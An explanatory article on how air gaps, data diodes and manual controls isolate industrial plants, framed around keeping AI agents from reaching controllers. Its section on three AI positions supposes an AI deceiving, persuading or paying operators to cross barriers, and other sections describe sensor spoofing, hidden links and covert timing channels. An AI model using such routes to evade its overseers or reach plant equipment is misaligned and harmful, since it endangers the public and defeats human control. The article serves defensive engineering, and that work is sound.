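# Air gaps, data diodes and non-networked controls as barriers to AI access

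## How industrial plants are controlled, and what isolating them means

Air gaps, data diodes and non-networked controls are barriers between the outside world and the computers that run power stations, waterworks, pipelines and factories. An air gap is the absence of any wired or wireless link. A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Non-networked controls are valves, relays and switches that work without any network. The computers behind these barriers are called operational technology (OT), which covers the devices and networks that monitor and control physical processes, as opposed to office IT. Operators put up the barriers to keep out human intruders, but they also matter for AI, because an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks on its own) could act on the physical world if it reached a plant's controllers.

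NIST, the US standards institute, says in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that early OT systems stood alone, ran proprietary protocols and used specialised hardware. Owners have since moved to ordinary computers, operating systems and network equipment, which cost less and let business staff see production figures and technicians log in remotely. The plants lost much of their isolation as a result.

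### One control loop, from the water to the office

The City of Winnipeg's *Control Narrative* (2021) describes one of the city's pumping stations, where two pumps empty an underground chamber called the wet well. When the water reaches a first level, the lead pump starts. If the water rises to a second level, the lag pump starts too. As the level falls, the lag pump stops first, then the lead pump.

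The loop begins with a sensor that measures the level in the chamber. Anyone who can falsify its reading can control the pumps without changing any program. For example, a false low reading leaves the pumps off while the chamber fills. NIST notes that many sensors and actuators, and the protocols they use, have no means of authentication, so an intruder with access to their wiring could replay old readings or invent new ones.

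The reading goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and breakers in a fixed cycle. The PLC stores its program and its set points, the levels at which it acts, in its own memory, so it can keep running the pumps when the network above it fails. Many PLCs have a key switch that someone must turn by hand at the cabinet, and NIST advises owners to leave the key in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the controller.

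The next component is the actuator, here a pump motor and the drive that sets its speed. A switch has three positions, Hand, Off and Auto, and the PLC controls the pump only in Auto. In Hand, a person at the station runs it, and an emergency stop button will halt it. Some machines have no manual controls beside them. The City of Winnipeg (2022) defines a "PLC Only" mode, in which the manual controls exist only on the operator's screen. A worker standing at such a machine cannot override the computer without cutting the machine's power.

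The operator's screen, or human-machine interface (HMI), displays the state of the process and lets an operator change set points and other parameters. At the Winnipeg station, an operator with the password can change the pumps' speed from the HMI. The SCADA server, one step up, runs the supervisory software that operators use to monitor and command many controllers, often over long distances. In an example from NIST, the control centre polls its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new set points when needed. Anyone who commands the SCADA server therefore has an HMI operator's control over every station.

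The engineering workstation gives more control than an operator has, because engineers use it to write the PLC's program and load it onto the controller. An operator can set a bad start level, but someone who can change the program can also delete the check that would reject that setting, or make the controller report a normal level while the chamber overflows.

The office network comes last. In NIST's example, it connects to every control centre, and technicians can log in to field sites for repairs. Office staff mostly need to read data such as flows, running hours and alarms. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies advise in the NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026) that monitoring, analytics and business systems should observe the equipment and have no direct means of commanding it.

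Engineers commonly sort these parts into the numbered layers of the Purdue model. Level 0 is sensors and actuators, levels 1 and 2 are controllers and their immediate supervision, level 3 is plant-wide operations, and levels 4 and 5 are business systems. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit traffic only between neighbouring layers, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot address a controller directly. The industrial security standard IEC 62443 uses more flexible terms. It calls a group of devices with similar security needs a zone, and a controlled path between zones a conduit. Both schemes show where barriers belong, but the strength of each barrier depends on how the owner builds it.

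### Separation and isolation

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*, multinational guidance of July 2026 on isolating vital systems, distinguishes physical separation from isolation. Physical separation means that two networks share no active equipment, such as switches, routers, repeaters, multiplexers or computers. The rule extends to backup power, since nobody on a less critical network should be able to control the plant's generators. The networks may share a plain cable if plant and office traffic run through separate pairs of fibres. Isolation is the ability to disconnect a system from all others and keep it working.

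The Directorate makes separation a precondition of physical isolation. If one server runs both office and plant programs, an operator can't disconnect them from each other by unplugging a cable. Even a network with its own switches and servers may stop working properly when isolated, because it gets its time signal from the internet. A plant that is physically separate and can be isolated within minutes is still not air-gapped if a link to the office carries data all day.

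Water and power utilities have sites that are far apart, and they often connect them over lines rented from a telecoms carrier, so they can't physically separate those links. The Directorate accepts strong encryption instead, provided that a dedicated device on the plant's side does the encrypting and the utility treats the carrier as "untrusted and potentially hostile". This encryption stops the carrier, or an intruder in its network, from reading or forging commands, but it doesn't prevent the line from going down.

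### Grades of barrier

Barriers differ most usefully in what has to fail before someone gets past them.

**Settings on shared equipment** are the weakest form of isolation. A virtual local area network (VLAN) makes one physical switch behave like several, so office and plant traffic can pass through the same box but stay separate. An access list tells a router which addresses may exchange data. This separation, called logical isolation, ends when someone changes a line of configuration, either by mistake or after taking over the account that manages the switch. The Australian Signals Directorate rates such controls "minimally effective" for keeping vital systems apart from others and accepts them only as a stopgap. The NCSC sets access lists and route filters as the minimum between zones inside a plant.

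**A firewall with a buffer zone** is harder for an intruder to get through. The firewall passes only traffic that its rules allow. The buffer zone, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), is a small network between the office and plant networks, where office staff can query a copy of the plant's records without connecting to the plant network. An intruder must exploit a flaw or a careless rule in the firewall, or take over a server in the buffer zone and use its permitted connection to the plant. Firewall flaws do turn up, and the NCSC warns that devices at the network's edge are especially exposed to attackers who exploit known flaws.

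Outgoing traffic gets less attention than incoming traffic. NIST finds that practice varies considerably and recommends rules as strict as those for incoming traffic. The NCSC advises that every connection start from inside the plant, so that no port is open to the outside. This is sound advice, but an ordinary connection also carries replies, so a program inside the plant can open one and receive instructions through it.

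**A data diode** is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. As the NCSC points out, no misconfiguration can restore the reverse path. To send a command into a plant whose diode points outward, someone would have to rewire the diode or find another route. NIST lists unidirectional gateways (diodes with software on each side) next to firewalls as means of logical separation, which understates the difference, because a firewall relies on settings that can be changed. A diode controls only the direction of data, so one that points inward, for instance to bring in updates, will let in harmful files as well as good ones.

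**An air gap** leaves no link to attack, so an attacker needs someone to carry something across or to create a link that should not exist. Both are ordinary events. The Australian Signals Directorate expects operators of isolated systems to rely on removable media such as USB sticks, and warns that the machines that scan those media may miss updates. The NCSC gives the examples of an infected laptop plugged into a production network and a radio link that appears on no diagram. An air gap is therefore not always a stronger barrier than a diode. An air-gapped plant whose staff carry files in every week may be easier to enter than one that sends its records out through a diode and seldom needs USB sticks.

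**A function with no digital input** differs from the rest because it protects the physical process without changing the computers. For example, a mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure beneath it exceeds a fixed value. NIST sorts such equipment into gauges and alarms that work without software, hand-operated valves and breakers, and analogue controls such as governors, relays and rupture discs. None of these can receive a message, so someone has to go to the device to tamper with it. Each one covers only the condition it was designed for, and the hand-operated ones are slow because an operator may first have to drive to the site.

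### What an intruder needs

"Access" to a plant is really five things, and a barrier may remove one while leaving the others in place.

1. *A way in for code or data.* This can be a network connection, a USB stick, a supplier's update or a forged sensor reading.
2. *A return channel.* This is a link by which an intruder inside a system reports back and receives new instructions.
3. *Information about the process.* The intruder has to find out which controller runs which pump, and at what levels. The NCSC recommends encryption at the network's boundary partly to keep attackers from learning this.
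4. *Knowledge of how to use it.* Someone has to turn the facts about the plant into a sequence of commands that does harm.
5. *Equipment able to cause the effect.* A program cannot open a valve that has no motor.

Designers sometimes settle the fifth point through a plant's physical structure. At a municipal well that Nasby (2020) describes, they made the underground chamber where the disinfectant acts large enough to keep the water there for the time needed, even in the worst case, to meet the required hundredfold reduction in viruses. No command can shrink the chamber, but its size protects against little besides water flowing through too fast. An intruder who could cut off the disinfectant could still make the treatment fail.

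| Barrier | Way in | Return channel | Information | Knowledge | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings on shared equipment | Closed until a setting changes | Closed until a setting changes | Hidden until a setting changes | Untouched | Untouched |
| Firewall and buffer zone | Narrowed to permitted services | Narrowed, if outgoing rules are strict | Copies of records remain readable | Untouched | Untouched |
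| Data diode pointing outward | Removed on that link | Reports can leave, instructions cannot enter | Live data flows out | Untouched | Untouched |
| Air gap | Network route removed; media and laptops remain | Removed while the gap holds | Live data removed; documents elsewhere remain | Untouched | Untouched |
| Function with no digital input | Removed for that function only | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Removed for the one effect it prevents |

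The knowledge column is the same in every row because manuals, textbooks and experience lie outside any plant, and no barrier around the plant can block access to them. Information is also harder to confine than it looks. The Australian Signals Directorate lists the document systems that hold controllers' configurations and firmware among the services that plants often share with the rest of the business. An intruder may therefore be able to study a plant in detail from the office side of an intact barrier.

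Still, the five requirements interact. An intruder with a return channel can learn by trial, sending a command and watching the water level. Without one, the intruder has to get everything right before the code goes in, which takes far more information and skill. Cutting the return channel therefore makes the third and fourth requirements harder to meet, but doesn't remove them.

### Three positions for an AI

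The barriers apply differently according to where the AI stands.

*An AI agent outside the plant* is in the same position as any remote intruder. It needs all five things, and every grade of barrier obstructs it.

*An AI inside the plant* is one that the owner installed, say to predict failures or tune the pumps. The owner has already given it a way in and information about the process. If it is allowed to write set points, it can also control the equipment, and it needs no return channel because it makes its decisions on site. An air gap around the site doesn't separate the AI from the controllers, so the useful barrier is one between them. A diode can carry readings from the controllers to the AI, while a person enters any change by hand. This arrangement is awkward in some industrial systems that NIST describes, where the platform that forwards commands to equipment may run in a distant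 data centre or in the cloud. An AI on such a platform has an insider's powers even though it runs outside the plant, and an air gap would stop it from doing its job.

*An AI that works through people* may persuade an operator, or deceive or pay a contractor. It may also get in without doing anything underhand, as when an engineer asks it for a control program, skims the result and loads it. The person provides the way in and, by describing what happened afterwards, the return channel. Someone with a badge, a password and the key to the PLC cabinet can carry a file over an air gap and turn a hand valve. A relief valve will still open by itself unless that person deliberately disables it. The relevant barrier is organisational. The NCSC advises operators to divide duties so that no single system, role or individual has complete control of a critical function. The AI would then have to win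 over several people where one might otherwise have been enough.

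## Air gaps: what disconnection requires and how it is lost

An air gap between a plant and its office requires more than unplugging the cable that connects them. The plant's computers usually depend on office machines for services such as logins, backups and the correct time, and each of those services is a link. The owner has to replace them all inside the plant, and then stop anyone from adding a new link over the decades that the plant runs.

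### What a true air gap requires

The Australian Signals Directorate tells owners to remove dependencies such as shared servers. Many companies run office and plant programs in virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine under a control program called a hypervisor. Anyone who takes over the hypervisor controls every virtual machine on it, so an intruder can get from an office program to a plant program without crossing a network cable. Shared storage creates a similar route, because a plant computer may open a file that an office computer has altered. A shared backup server is riskier still, because it must be able to overwrite the machines it restores.

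Windows networks usually check passwords against a central directory, such as Microsoft's Active Directory. If the plant and the office share a directory, a stolen administrator account may give an attacker access to computers on both sides. If the owner cuts the link without replacing the directory, operators may be unable to log in. The plant therefore needs its own directory, along with its own servers for assigning network addresses, looking up names and issuing digital certificates. It also needs its own clock. A satellite receiver can supply the time, but the receiver is a radio, and someone nearby could send it false signals.

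No other radio or modem can remain either. The Directorate tells owners to look for mobile, satellite, Wi-Fi and point-to-point radio links, and to record who owns each connection, which outside company provides it and what information it carries. To check that two networks are separate, it recommends inspecting the routing tables (the lists of networks that each router can reach) and regularly trying to contact each network from the other. These tests will reveal a forgotten route between office and plant, but not a modem that a supplier dials directly, because its traffic never touches the office network. Someone has to open the cabinets to look for such modems.

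### How gaps disappear

Maintenance is one reason links come back. In SC Media's *Just 13% of network segments are OT-only, says Forescout Research*, John Strand, who runs a company that tests networks by breaking into them, points out that much plant equipment is old, hard to manage and still in need of remote administration. A supplier's technician who can log in from another city may fix a fault in an hour instead of a day. The Australian Signals Directorate wants owners to list vendors' emergency access as well as their routine access, which is sensible because a link that has gone unused for years is easy to forget.

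Strand finds that organisations use cellular networks to connect sites too remote for an ordinary line. A cellular modem in a pumping station's cabinet has its own path to the outside, so its traffic doesn't pass through the office firewall, and the staff who manage that firewall may not know about it. If the modem gives a controller a public internet address, anyone who scans for it can find it. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* recounts an April 2026 US advisory about Iranian-affiliated intruders who targeted such controllers.

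Plant owners deliberately build data feeds from their control systems to their office networks. Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011) dates this practice to the mid-1990s, when process industries began connecting their control systems to business planning software. Its writer had just joined Waterfall, a maker of unidirectional gateways. According to the paper, live figures on inventory, product quality and equipment use generally cut a large facility's costs by 3 to 8 percent. It adds that plants can usually run safely without the feed, but few can do so profitably. An air gap therefore has a running cost, and a manager who removes it may see a return within the year.

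Laptops are a less obvious way across the gap. An engineer may read email on the office network in the morning and connect the same laptop to a PLC in the afternoon, exposing the PLC to any malware the laptop has picked up. If the laptop's Wi-Fi is on while it is plugged into the PLC, it can also connect the two sides directly, giving an intruder a return channel for as long as the job lasts.

Devices unrelated to operations also end up on production networks. Help Net Security's *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (2026) reports a survey by Claroty, a security vendor, of more than 45 million devices at over 30,000 critical infrastructure sites. Claroty found 963 game consoles at industrial sites, 89.5 percent of them on production networks. It also found 3,425 Teslas across all the sites, which employees had connected to company Wi-Fi to download updates.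 Claroty rated only 30 of the industrial consoles as high risk, so the larger concern is that someone could connect a console to a production network and leave it there.

Undocumented radio links are harder to find because there is no cable to follow. A technician might fit a wireless access point to avoid standing beside a noisy machine, then change jobs. Old controllers often have only a serial port, but a small converter box can connect them to a modern network. Computer Weekly's *Warum OT-Endpunkte zum Sicherheitsrisiko werden* reports that tens of thousands of these converters are reachable online, often with their factory passwords. They serve substations, waterworks and rail signals, and an intruder who controls one could falsify a pressure or flow reading before it reaches the SCADA software.

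An attacker can also add a connection to an air-gapped system. Power grids and railways have field cabinets beside roads and tracks, and the consultancy DNV's *Air-gapped systems* warns that someone could open one and hide a small computer inside. If that computer has a radio, the attacker can then work remotely.

### A forgotten line at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had no air gap in 2003, but its staff believed that a firewall protected its network. On 25 January, the network was infected by Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself between machines without human help) that had bypassed the firewall. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. An infected server sent 376-byte packets to random internet addresses, and any vulnerable server that received one began to do the same.

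The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2003), traced the worm's path. FirstEnergy, the plant's operator, had a corporate firewall that blocked the port Slammer used. But a consultant who supplied software for one of FirstEnergy's servers had a T1 line (a leased digital telephone line) that connected to the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected a server at the consultant's company and travelled over the T1 line into FirstEnergy's corporate network. It then spread to the plant network, because no firewall separated the plant network from the corporate one.

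The copies produced so much traffic that the plant's computers, which had slowed down in the morning, could no longer communicate. At 4:50 p.m. the operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and at 5:13 p.m. they lost the plant process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Operators use both systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, according to CBS News, though neither formally counts as safety equipment.

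No harm followed. The NRC found that the plant's control and protection functions kept working, and the reactor had been offline since February 2002, when workers discovered a hole in its steel cap. HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003), a repost of SecurityFocus reporting, adds that the worm did not affect the display system's analogue backup. Slammer existed only in the server's memory, so staff removed it by shutting the server down. They then installed Microsoft's patch.

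FirstEnergy had received two warnings before the infection. In February 2002 the NRC alerted plant operators to outside connections that bypass network protections. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done. Microsoft released its patch in July 2002, six months before the worm appeared, but the engineers did not know about it. After the infection, the company began documenting every external connection and put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks.

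Nobody had aimed Slammer at a nuclear plant, and the worm had only one of the five things an intruder needs, a way in. It still made two monitoring systems unavailable to the operators, because flooding a network requires no knowledge of the process the network supports.

### What still has to cross

Eric Byres, a controls engineer and security specialist, writes in a column for Communications of the ACM that a control system still needs files from outside after its owner unplugs the network, and that engineers will carry them in on a USB stick or a laptop. A consultant may send new control logic to correct a fault that has been causing downtime, Adobe may issue a fix for the program in which staff read their manuals, or the laboratory may have a recipe that will improve the product. Operating system patches and new antivirus signatures also arrive throughout the year.

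Information also has to come out. Outside specialists who watch for intrusions need the plant's logs, and DNV points out that sending data out of an isolated system weakens the gap. If the owner keeps the logs inside, staff on site have to detect and handle any intrusion themselves.

The owner could refuse most incoming files, but the plant's computers would then go without fixes for known flaws. Those flaws matter more in an air-gapped plant because, DNV finds, such plants tend to have weaker internal defences. Their operators trust everything inside, so they divide the network into fewer parts, have laxer logins and monitor less. Malware from one infected USB stick could therefore spread far through the network.

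Many sites therefore make staff take removable media, such as USB sticks, to a checking station before bringing them into the plant. Engineers call the station a "sheep dip", after the bath in which farmers rid sheep of parasites. It is a separate computer whose antivirus software compares each file with signatures of known malicious code. If the software finds nothing, staff carry the stick into the plant or copy the approved files to a second stick that never leaves. NIST's two-page draft *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* gives plant operators and manufacturers advice on using USB devices securely.

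The Australian Signals Directorate warns that these stations may miss updates. Connecting a station to the internet keeps it current, but an intruder who compromises it can then infect every stick on its way into the plant. If the station stays offline, someone has to bring it new signatures by hand. A station updated monthly can be a month behind and pass malicious code that appeared in the meantime.

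Updating the signatures would solve only part of the problem, because this kind of scanner recognises only what someone has already catalogued. Stuxnet, which spread by USB stick among other ways, was new when it reached its target. A reader who commented on Byres's writing raised the case of Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, whose makers had disguised malicious code as a signed Microsoft update. A scanner would also miss a harmful control program, such as a file that tells a pump to start at too high a water level, because such a file contains no malicious code in the antivirus sense.

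The useful check for those files is to compare them with what the engineers meant to install. The Eurasia Review article recommends tying each critical change to approved work, keeping protected reference copies of the control logic, and recording what changed and when. These checks take time and need someone who understands the process, but they could also catch a harmful program that an AI agent wrote.

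### Counting the links

Sean McGurk, who directed the cybersecurity operations centre at the Department of Homeland Security, gave the best-known figure on lost air gaps at a US House subcommittee hearing on 25 May 2011. *#1 ICS and SCADA Security Myth* (Byres, 2011) quotes him as saying that, in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his department had never found a control network separate from the company's office network. It found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

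McGurk's figures show that complete separation was rare, but they don't measure how easily an intruder could have used the connections, because they count a well-guarded link the same as an open one. His sample also left out publicly owned utilities, which may partly explain why he disagreed with Digital Bond's writer, who reported in the same year that air gaps were still routine in the water sector.

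In September 2026 Forescout, another security vendor, published a newer analysis of how plant equipment is mixed with other devices, covering 47,700 network segments at 209 organisations. Only 13 percent of the segments that held OT devices held nothing else. Infosecurity Magazine's *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* reports that only 2 percent of the segments with IP cameras contained just cameras, and that the rest typically had workstations and servers on them too. A segment with nothing but controllers on it may still have a router that leads to the office, so the share of truly isolated OT segments must be 13 percent or lower. One commentator in SC Media therefore read too much into the figure by describing the 13 percent as "genuinely isolated". Strand thought even 13 percent sounded high, and said that he consistently sees real air gaps only in classified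 environments.

Counts of equipment on the open internet reach the millions. Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026) summarises a report by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, based on scans from 2024. Palo Alto's scanning service, Cortex Xpanse, looks for machines that answer on public internet addresses and identifies them by their replies, a method called fingerprinting.

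| What Cortex Xpanse counted in 2024 | Number | Rise since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations of exposed OT devices | over 110 million | 138% |
| Distinct OT devices and services | 19,633,628 | 332% |
| Internet addresses that hosted them | 1.77 million | 41.6% |

The middle row is the most likely to mislead because it adds devices and services together, and one machine can offer several services. Dividing it by the number of addresses gives about 11 entries per address for 2024, and the growth rates imply fewer than 4 the year before. Owners are unlikely to have tripled the equipment behind each address in a year, so better fingerprinting probably accounts for some of the rise. The number of addresses is a safer guide, and it grew by two fifths.

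Most of these entries are also unlikely to be power station controllers. Several of the products that appeared most often are for managing buildings, including Tridium's Niagara, which commonly controls heating and ventilation. Some exposed devices show only a login page, so an outsider who can reach one cannot always command it. Still, an exposed device gives an AI agent outside the plant a place to start.

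### Is the air gap a myth?

Byres based his argument on figures like McGurk's. Modern control systems, he argues, need a "steady diet" of information from outside. When the network is cut, staff bring that information in on laptops and USB sticks, which are harder to manage and, in his view, just as easy to infect. He also noted that manufacturers had stopped recommending air gaps. In a 2011 security notice, Siemens told customers they could use an air gap to isolate their automation networks, but it removed the advice a few months later. Byres could find no air gap in the major vendors' engineering manuals. He made exceptions for trivial systems, such as his home thermostat, and perhaps for the reactor controls of nuclear plants.

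Byres considers firewalls and data diodes valuable, as he explained in *SCADA Air Gaps* after some readers took this as an attack on barriers in general. He objects to the belief that anyone can truly isolate a control system. An owner who holds that belief relies on a single defence, with no other if it fails, and stops watching for the files that people carry in.

In reply, Digital Bond's writer accepted that files and insiders will get through, and that someone may add a connection by accident, but disputed the conclusion. A plant with no network link to the outside can't catch a worm from an outside network, and no one outside can flood it with traffic or steer an intrusion step by step. Hardware that only sends data out gives much the same protection and still lets the office receive the plant's figures. On this view, the need to bring in patches is a poor reason to leave a two-way connection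 open all day. The writer also denied that air gaps had died out, since many industries still used them for their safety systems, and nuclear security rules of the time let owners choose between an air gap and one-way hardware for the most sensitive networks.

Paul Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro, whom Byres had quoted as a believer in air gaps, wrote in the comments below Byres's article that he had come to think them unworkable for many businesses. But he said that real physical isolation still removes most threats, and he called it "disingenuous" to say that nobody could achieve it.

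Both sides had a commercial interest in the argument. Byres's articles appeared on the website of Tofino, which makes industrial firewalls, and the reply came from an employee of a gateway maker. They largely agree on the facts, since both expect data to keep crossing the gap. They disagree about Byres's claim that a USB stick is as dangerous as a network connection, and on this point the reply is more convincing. A stick may carry malicious code in, but it gives an intruder no live return channel. Slammer could not have reached Davis-Besse on its own without a network connection. The report by Palo Alto Networks and its partners also finds that over 70 percent of attacks on OT begin in office IT. If that share is roughly right, an owner who removes the office link, or makes it one-way, closes the route that most of these attackers take.

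Byres's claim about how belief in isolation affects people is better supported. Xu Zou, a Palo Alto executive, told Help Net Security that many organisations still treat their plants as air-gapped and only start looking for an attacker once one has reached the plant floor. Strand has found that most networks whose owners call them air-gapped aren't. He would settle for a written plan to disconnect quickly during an incident, and Australian officials likewise treat full disconnection as a last resort, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infra*.

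US guidance is moving towards defences inside the boundary. On 21 September 2026 NIST released a draft of the fourth revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* and invited comments until 30 November. The announcement does not mention air gaps. The additions it lists include guidelines on monitoring networks, protecting the functions that manage a system and applying "zero trust", the practice of checking each request for access even when it comes from inside the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* reports that other US agencies took the same direction in April, judging perimeter defences insufficient on their own. Zero-trust checks would help with the lax internal security that DNV describes. They don't require an outside connection, so an air-gapped plant can use them too, but it has to run the login and certificate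 servers on site and find a way to keep them up to date.

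## Data diodes and unidirectional gateways

Staff in most offices mainly need to read a plant's data, so a data diode that only lets data out of the plant suits them. Plants rarely use a diode by itself, though, because ordinary programs stop working when they get no replies. A unidirectional gateway adds software on both sides of the diode to handle the missing replies.

### The one-way link

An ordinary fibre-optic connection has two strands. At each end, a light source feeds one strand and a light sensor reads the other, so both devices can send and receive. A data diode has a single strand, with a light source on the plant's side and a sensor on the office's side. The source flashes to encode the data, and the sensor turns the flashes into an electrical signal. The office side has no light source and the plant side has no sensor, so no program on either side can make the diode carry data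 from the office to the plant.

Engineers can build a data diode from standard equipment. They physically disconnect the transmit or the receive line, as Scott's *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (2015) explains. Network ports usually shut down when no light reaches them, since darkness normally means a broken fibre. Engineers therefore have to disable this automatic shutdown or shine a separate light that carries no data into the sender's port.

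A link built this way stays one-way even if an intruder controls the computers at both ends. It can also be fast. One commercial unit carries up to 1 gigabit per second, and a 2019 demonstration used parts rated at 100 gigabits per second.

Some products sold as diodes enforce the direction with software, so buyers still have to check how a product works. The NCSC describes an even simpler setup, in which a protocol that needs no replies runs over an ordinary network and the network's rules block traffic in the other direction. This costs little, but a change of settings can undo it. The NCSC suggests considering hardware controls where the threat or the risk is high.

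### How a gateway copies a plant's data

Many programs exchange data through TCP, a set of rules under which two computers open a connection before sending data. The first computer sends a request, the second replies, and the first confirms the reply. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything that isn't acknowledged. A diode blocks the reply to the opening request, so the sender retries a few times and gives up.

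Industrial protocols have the same problem. In Modbus, a common one, a computer requests a reading from a controller, which replies. An office computer on the receiving side of an outward diode cannot send that request.

A gateway solves this by running a separate two-way exchange on each side of the diode. A server inside the plant requests new values from the historian, the database that records the plant's measurements over time. It sends them through the diode in numbered packets that need no reply. A second server, on the office side, unpacks them and writes them to a replica of the historian. Office staff query the replica, so their queries don't reach the plant.

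Owl Cyber Defense's *Nuclear Power Facility Meets US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Cybersecurity Regulations*, a vendor's account of one of its own installations, describes a nuclear plant that copies its data this way. One program replicates the historian, and another reproduces Modbus data from the plant's critical equipment. The NCSC recommends placing the replica in the buffer zone, where authenticated business programs can query it.

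The replica is an ordinary server, so someone who breaks into it can show the office false figures. The plant's own historian and the operators' screens remain correct, because nothing can travel back to alter them. Managers who act on the false figures might still give the operators a bad order.

Installing a gateway takes more care than installing a firewall. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed diode can harm operations, for example by dropping handshakes, the exchanges that open a connection. If engineers overlook a program that needs a reply from the other side, that program may hang once the diode is installed. The Directorate therefore tells operators to get specialist advice first.

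### Losing packets without knowing it

The sender also cannot tell when a packet is lost. OPSWAT's *Unidirectional Security Gateway and Data Diode Guide* (2022), from a company that sells such gateways, acknowledges that fibre-based diodes may have problems with reliable transmission. The usual remedy is to send everything more than once.

Suppose each packet has a probability *p* of being lost, and the sender transmits it *r* times. The packet is missing only if all *r* copies are lost, which has probability *p*^*r*. It therefore arrives with probability 1 − *p*^*r*. For a file of *N* packets to arrive whole, every packet must arrive, so the probability is

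(1 − *p*^*r*)^*N*

A one-gigabyte file sent as a million 1,000-byte packets over a link that loses one packet in 10,000 will lose 100 packets on average, and its chance of arriving whole is about 4 in 10^44. If the file is sent twice, the chance of losing both copies of a given packet is one in 100 million, and the whole file arrives about 99 percent of the time. A plant that sends one such file a day would still lose one roughly every three months. Sending a third copy cuts the failure rate to about one in a million files.

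The formula assumes that packets are lost independently, but real losses often come in bursts. The receiving computer may pause to write to its disk and run out of room for new packets, and it cannot signal the sender to slow down. A loose connector can also briefly interrupt the light. If each burst destroys 1,000 packets in a row and the average loss is still one in 10,000, the bursts come about ten million packets apart, and the results differ greatly from the formula's.

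| How the sender transmits the million packets | Chance of a whole file, independent losses | Chance of a whole file, bursts of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Practically 0 | About 90% |
| Each packet twice in a row | About 99% | About 82% |
| The whole file, then the whole file again | About 99% | Over 99.9% |

When packets are lost in bursts, sending each packet twice in a row is worse than sending it once, because the second copy falls into the same burst as the first and the longer transmission encounters more bursts. Spacing the copies apart works far better, but it doubles the traffic, and the receiver has to wait for the second pass to replace any missing packets.

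An error-correcting code needs much less extra traffic than sending everything twice. In a simple version, the sender treats ten packets as numbers, adds them up and sends the total as an eleventh packet. If one of the ten goes missing, the receiver subtracts the other nine from the total to recover it. A stronger code might add 20 repair packets to every 200 data packets, which is 10 percent more traffic, so that any 200 of the 220 are enough to rebuild the block. The sender then takes packets from 100 blocks in turn, so consecutive packets belong to different blocks. If 1,000 packets in a row are lost, each block loses only ten, and the code can replace up to 20.

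If an outage is too long for the code to correct, the receiving server can detect the gap in the packet numbers and raise an alarm on the office side. Someone then has to telephone the plant and ask for the data again.

The US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump has a narrow reverse path that carries only acknowledgements. More programs work across it than across a diode, but the timing of the acknowledgements can carry a message. An intruder who controlled both sides could send one bit with each acknowledgement by making it arrive promptly or late. At 100 acknowledgements a second, a 1,000-byte program would take 80 seconds to cross. In a plant that sends data outward, such a path would let malware inside the plant receive messages from outside.

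### Which way the diode points

Government organisations developed the first data diodes in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly to protect secrets. The diodes let a classified network receive reports from outside but stopped documents from leaving by the same link. The security manual of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, still describes diodes as protection for the more highly classified network.

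Industrial plants usually need a diode that points outward. People who live below a dam, for example, have to know how much water it is releasing. That figure is no secret, but a two-way connection used to publish it might also let someone outside open the floodgates. The diode lets the public read the flow without giving anyone outside a way to control the gates.

An inward diode protects against spying better than it protects against sabotage. It lets malicious files in, but a spying program cannot send secrets out. A program written to damage a plant does not need to send anything out. Slammer, the worm at Davis-Besse, spread by single packets that needed no reply, so an inward diode that forwarded whatever it received would have let it in. An outward diode would have stopped it.

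With an outward diode, an AI agent that has broken into the office network can read the plant's live data in the replica, but it cannot send commands to the plant through the diode.

Inward diodes are still useful in industry. The NCSC suggests them for bringing data that is hard to inspect, such as logs and recordings of network traffic, into an isolated network where analysts look for intrusions. If a malicious file compromises the analysts' computers, it can't send anything out through the diode. Scott lists patch management among the tasks that suit diodes, along with copying data, monitoring and remote backups. Patches have to travel into the plant, so an owner who wants all of these may need to buy a diode for each direction.

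### Two diodes facing opposite ways

Two data diodes pointing in opposite directions can together amount to an ordinary two-way connection. Operators usually build such a pair to support an application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another and gets answers. The requests come in through one diode and the answers leave through the other. Software on the plant's side reads each request and matches it with its answer.

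That software has to process whatever comes in, so a request containing malformed data could exploit a flaw in it and run an intruder's code inside the plant. The code could then send results out through the second diode and receive new instructions through the first. The intruder would have two-way communication with the plant even though both diodes work as designed.

In guidance published in January 2026, the NCSC and its partner agencies call this arrangement an "anti-pattern", meaning a common design to avoid. They say a diode ensures only that data flows one way. The NCSC also objects to a single inward diode followed by software meant to make the content safe, if the owner presents this as a cross-domain solution. In both designs, unchecked hostile data reaches complex software on the trusted side.

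The NCSC accepts two-way data flow if something reliable examines the content. Some manufacturers sell gateways that use several diodes to carry two-way web traffic, and buyers should ask what is between the incoming diode and the first program that reads the data.

### Cross-domain solutions

A cross-domain solution is a set of hardware-backed checks that lets selected data pass between networks with different levels of trust. The idea is older than the data diode. In the late 1970s, US military researchers began building "guards", computers that released information from classified systems under strict conditions. One early guard sent every outgoing email to a human reviewer.

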